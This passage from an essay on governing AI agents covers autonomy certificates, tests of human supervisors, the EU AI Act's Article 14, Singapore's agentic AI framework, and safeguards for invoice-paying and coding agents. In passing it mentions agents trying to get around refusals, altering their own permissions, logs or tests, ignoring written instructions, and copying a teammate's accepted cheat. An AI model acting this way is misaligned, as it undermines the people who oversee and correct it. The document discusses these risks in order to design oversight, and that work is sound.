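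Deliberation does not always lead to more precaution. In 2017 a panel of South Koreans discussed whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors and favoured finishing them, and the government resumed construction. Replacing such a panel with software would be cheaper but does not seem to work. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to simulate 498 of the participants from their survey answers. The simulated citizens did not match the real panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

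Ordinary polls are too general to replace deliberation. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. A bank could not use either result to determine what its agent may do with a customer's account.

### Accountable institutions and outside review

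If people accept agents because they trust the institutions behind them, someone independent should check that the institutions deserve that trust. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body a working agent, with evidence that it stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The body would run its own tests and, if satisfied, issue a certificate for that level. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever it gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new setting.

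The reviewers could be government agencies, non-profit organizations or companies. A company that depends on developers' fees would have a reason to be lenient. Developers replace models within months, so slow renewals could leave many certificates out of date. Customers might also read "certified at level 2" as "safe", although the certificate would cover only how much the agent involves its user.

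A further problem is that the autonomy test Feng and colleagues suggest partly measures competence. They would run the agent without help, gradually add help until it succeeds, and assign its level from the help it needed. A clumsy agent that deletes files without asking might fail alone, succeed with help and get a low autonomy level, although nothing restrains it. A better test would record what the agent does when nobody answers its requests for permission.

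On the trust view, an outside reviewer should also have direct access to the agent, freedom to publish and the power to suspend the agent. Slovic's study of trust found that good news generally does little for trust, and the main exception was news that a local board could shut down a nuclear plant. METR, by contrast, depended on Anthropic's own report for its review of misalignment risk, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Developers may object that giving reviewers these powers would slow down harmless products, so governments could limit full reviews to agents whose failures could seriously harm outsiders.

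### Supervision tested for effectiveness

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether human supervision meets a legal standard. An auditor can use a checklist, asking whether the system has a stop button and whether its supervisor has been trained. Researchers can instead test supervisors as they monitor the system, counting how many of its errors the supervisors detect and correct.

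Checklists take little effort, but a company could pass one even if its supervisors catch none of the system's mistakes. Experiments can measure whether supervisors catch mistakes, but they require time and expertise, and the results may not apply to a different job or a later version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt.

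A company could also test supervisors during ordinary work by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests. If supervisors refused 40 of 50 imitations, the company could estimate that they catch about 80 per cent of such requests, with a plausible range from 67 to 89 per cent. Small businesses may be unable to afford this, but the firm that sells them the agent could run the tests for all its customers. The imitations would need to resemble real failures, or supervisors would learn to spot them.

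### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's main requirements for human oversight are in *Article 14*. The current text, published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

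No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027. According to the law firm VdA, the date for systems built into products or serving as their safety components is 2 August 2028. Article 14 covers only high-risk uses, which would probably include an agent that screens job applicants and probably exclude one that pays a company's invoices.

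Article 14 requires a human supervisor who can understand and stop the system, so having a person present is not enough. But it mainly describes what supervisors must be able to do, not how often they must succeed. A company might provide a clear display, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and still have a supervisor who knows about the bias but approves everything.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, requiring at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, much depends on technical standards. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete ones, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Regulators could make the article require effective control by having companies show how many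 planted errors their supervisors catch.

### What Singapore recommends

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), announced the IMDA framework in January. IMDA published a revised version in May. The framework is guidance and creates no legal duties, but it deals specifically with agents and is more concrete than Article 14 about whether supervision works.

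IMDA recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints", such as payments and permanent deletions. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. If no supervisor is available, the system should block the action. IMDA also prefers technical barriers to written instructions, so a company should remove an agent's access to a database instead of telling it not to look there. Before deployment, companies should attempt forbidden actions to check that the barriers work.

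IMDA suggests detecting careless supervision by tracking how often supervisors reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor rejects 0.1 per cent of requests and a supervisor who approves everything rejects none. Few companies would notice this difference, but planting 50 dangerous requests would reveal it at once.

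Singapore therefore comes closer than the EU to asking for effective control, but its guidance is only advisory. The EU's vaguer test will be binding from late 2027.

### Four combinations of perceived and assessed risk

A company deciding what to do with an agent should consider both how risky people think it is and how risky the evidence suggests it is.

| | Low assessed risk | High assessed risk |
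|---|---|---|
| **High perceived risk** | Publish the evidence, offer real controls and let people decline | Do not deploy until new limits reduce the danger |
| **Low perceived risk** | Deploy with logs and occasional checks | Restrict the agent at once and warn its users |

The most dangerous combination is high assessed risk and low perceived risk, because nobody demands protection and users are unlikely to watch closely. The company should then impose limits that work without users' attention. When both risks are high, public alarm is useful because it creates pressure to fix the problem, and a campaign to calm people would remove that pressure.

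If people fear an agent that seems safe, the company should first ask what they object to. They may be mistaken about the danger, which evidence could correct, or they may object to an agent acting without their consent, however safe it is. The company's own assessment may also be wrong, so if it has little evidence and the possible harm is severe, it should treat the assessed risk as high.

The table may need separate rows for users and bystanders. A manager who likes her AI agent may see little risk in it while her colleagues see a lot, so a company that surveys only its customers could miss the colleagues' objections.

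### An invoice-paying agent

Suppose a company that receives 1,000 invoices a month, typically for about €300, wants an agent to pay its suppliers. Assume that perceived risk is high, because the finance staff can easily imagine an empty account, and that the limits below reduce assessed risk from high to low.

The agent may spend up to €2,000 on one payment, €5,000 a week on one supplier and €20,000 a day in total. If it tried to pay a false €9,000 invoice in five instalments of €1,800 in the same week, the weekly limit would stop it after the second. The agent also cannot add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details. A clerk does this after calling a number already on file, because fraudsters often send convincing notices of a new account.

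The bank holds each payment until the next afternoon, and the clerk checks the list in the morning. If she is ill and nobody replaces her, the payments stay on hold. Releasing them automatically would let up to €60,000 leave the account unchecked during a three-day absence.

The bank's system should enforce these limits, since an agent could misread or ignore written instructions. IMDA describes a payroll agent at the data privacy company Terminal 3 that works on this principle. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets the maximum transfer and the records the agent may use. Separate hardware blocks anything outside those limits, and the agent never sees salaries or bank account numbers.

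Suppliers did not choose the agent, and a small supplier could run short of cash if the agent wrongly rejected its invoice. The company should therefore tell suppliers that an agent processes their invoices, give a reason for each rejection and name a person they can call. If the agent pays the wrong supplier or reveals someone's data, the company should tell those affected within one working day. The Philadelphia police did not learn about the false tip for 81 days. Staff should also record blocked attempts to exceed a limit, because these are warnings even when no money leaves the account.

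The company could give the agent more freedom after 3,000 consecutive payments without an error, which would take about three months. If someone had checked every payment, the error rate would then probably be below one in 1,000, by the rule of thumb for rare events. If the clerk had checked only a random tenth of them, she could conclude only that the rate was probably below about one in 100. After the 3,000 payments, the company might raise the limit per payment to €4,000, but it should check the larger payments separately, since success with small invoices is little evidence of how the agent handles complicated ones. A new model would have to start again at the old limit.

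### A coding agent with standing access

Suppose a software company gives a coding agent standing access to its systems, meaning a login that works at any time without new permission. The programmers have used the agent for months and like it, so perceived risk is low. But assessed risk is high, because the agent can reach live software and customers' data while nobody is watching.

The company should first replace the standing access with a login that covers one task and expires when the task ends. IMDA advises that an agent should have no more authority than the person it works for. The agent should also be unable to alter its own permissions, its logs, the backups or the tests of its code. A spending limit matters because an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large computing bill. The company might allow €100 a day for computing and no purchases.

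A company can release new code to 1 per cent of its customers before the rest. If it has 200,000 customers, a fault that appears within a day would affect 2,000 of them, and the company could restore the previous version. But that would not retrieve leaked data, and some faults stay hidden for months. The agent should therefore work with invented customer records unless a task requires real ones, and a person should approve any permanent deletion.

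The company should tell its customers that an agent helps write the software, and give them an address for reporting faults. The agent should not act on another organization's systems without the owner's permission, and notifying the owner afterwards is not enough. If the agent tries to get around a refusal, staff should report it that day, even if the attempt did no harm. The report should go to someone outside the development team, because the team may be reluctant to suspend a tool that helps it meet deadlines.

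GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, offers a model for widening access. According to IMDA, GovTech first let only its own employees use coding agents, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it set up central monitoring and tested its safeguards with simulated attacks. It then planned to extend access gradually to other agencies and later to contractors.

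The software company could also test its reviewers, for example by requiring them to catch at least 45 of 50 planted faults before the agent gets more access. Telling the programmers how many faults they missed would correct their underestimate of the risk. If the company wants several agents to work together, it should test them together, because Vaid found that agents that rarely cheated alone often copied a teammate's cheat when it had been accepted.

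### Winning acceptance and deserving it

Companies have a commercial reason to make customers feel safe, which is sometimes easier than making them safer. A badge, a friendly manner or an extra approval button could lower perceived risk without changing assessed risk. People may then use the agent more and check it less, which would make the deployment less safe even though the agent is the same.

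Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks a month and proposes a harmful action in one task out of 1,000. If users catch 40 per cent of these ten proposals, six do harm. If a reassuring badge then raises use to 15,000 tasks a month and lowers the share that users catch to 20 per cent, 12 of the 15 harmful proposals get through, twice as many as before.

Sunstein might object that the extra 5,000 tasks may have been more dangerous without the agent, just as Germany's electricity became more dangerous when the country replaced nuclear power with coal. If clerks doing those tasks caused harm once in every 500, they caused ten harms a month, and total harm fell from 16 before the badge to 12 after it. The objection is sound, but an honest method could do better than the badge. If people learned that the agent was safer than the clerks, and still caught 40 per cent of its harmful proposals, total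 harm would fall to nine.

One test of a safeguard is whether it would still reassure people who knew exactly how it worked. A bank's hold on payments would, as long as somebody checks the held payments, but an approval button might not if customers learned that most testers had approved a dangerous command. Companies should therefore measure both how much each safeguard increases people's willingness to use the agent and how many harmful actions it stops. If a safeguard only reassures people, the company should improve it or tell them how little protection it gives.

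Some people will still refuse to deal with an agent after hearing accurate evidence that it is safe. A supplier may want a person to handle her invoices because she can argue with a person. The company can reasonably charge her for the extra work if she has a real choice, but it should not treat her refusal as a misunderstanding that better publicity would correct.
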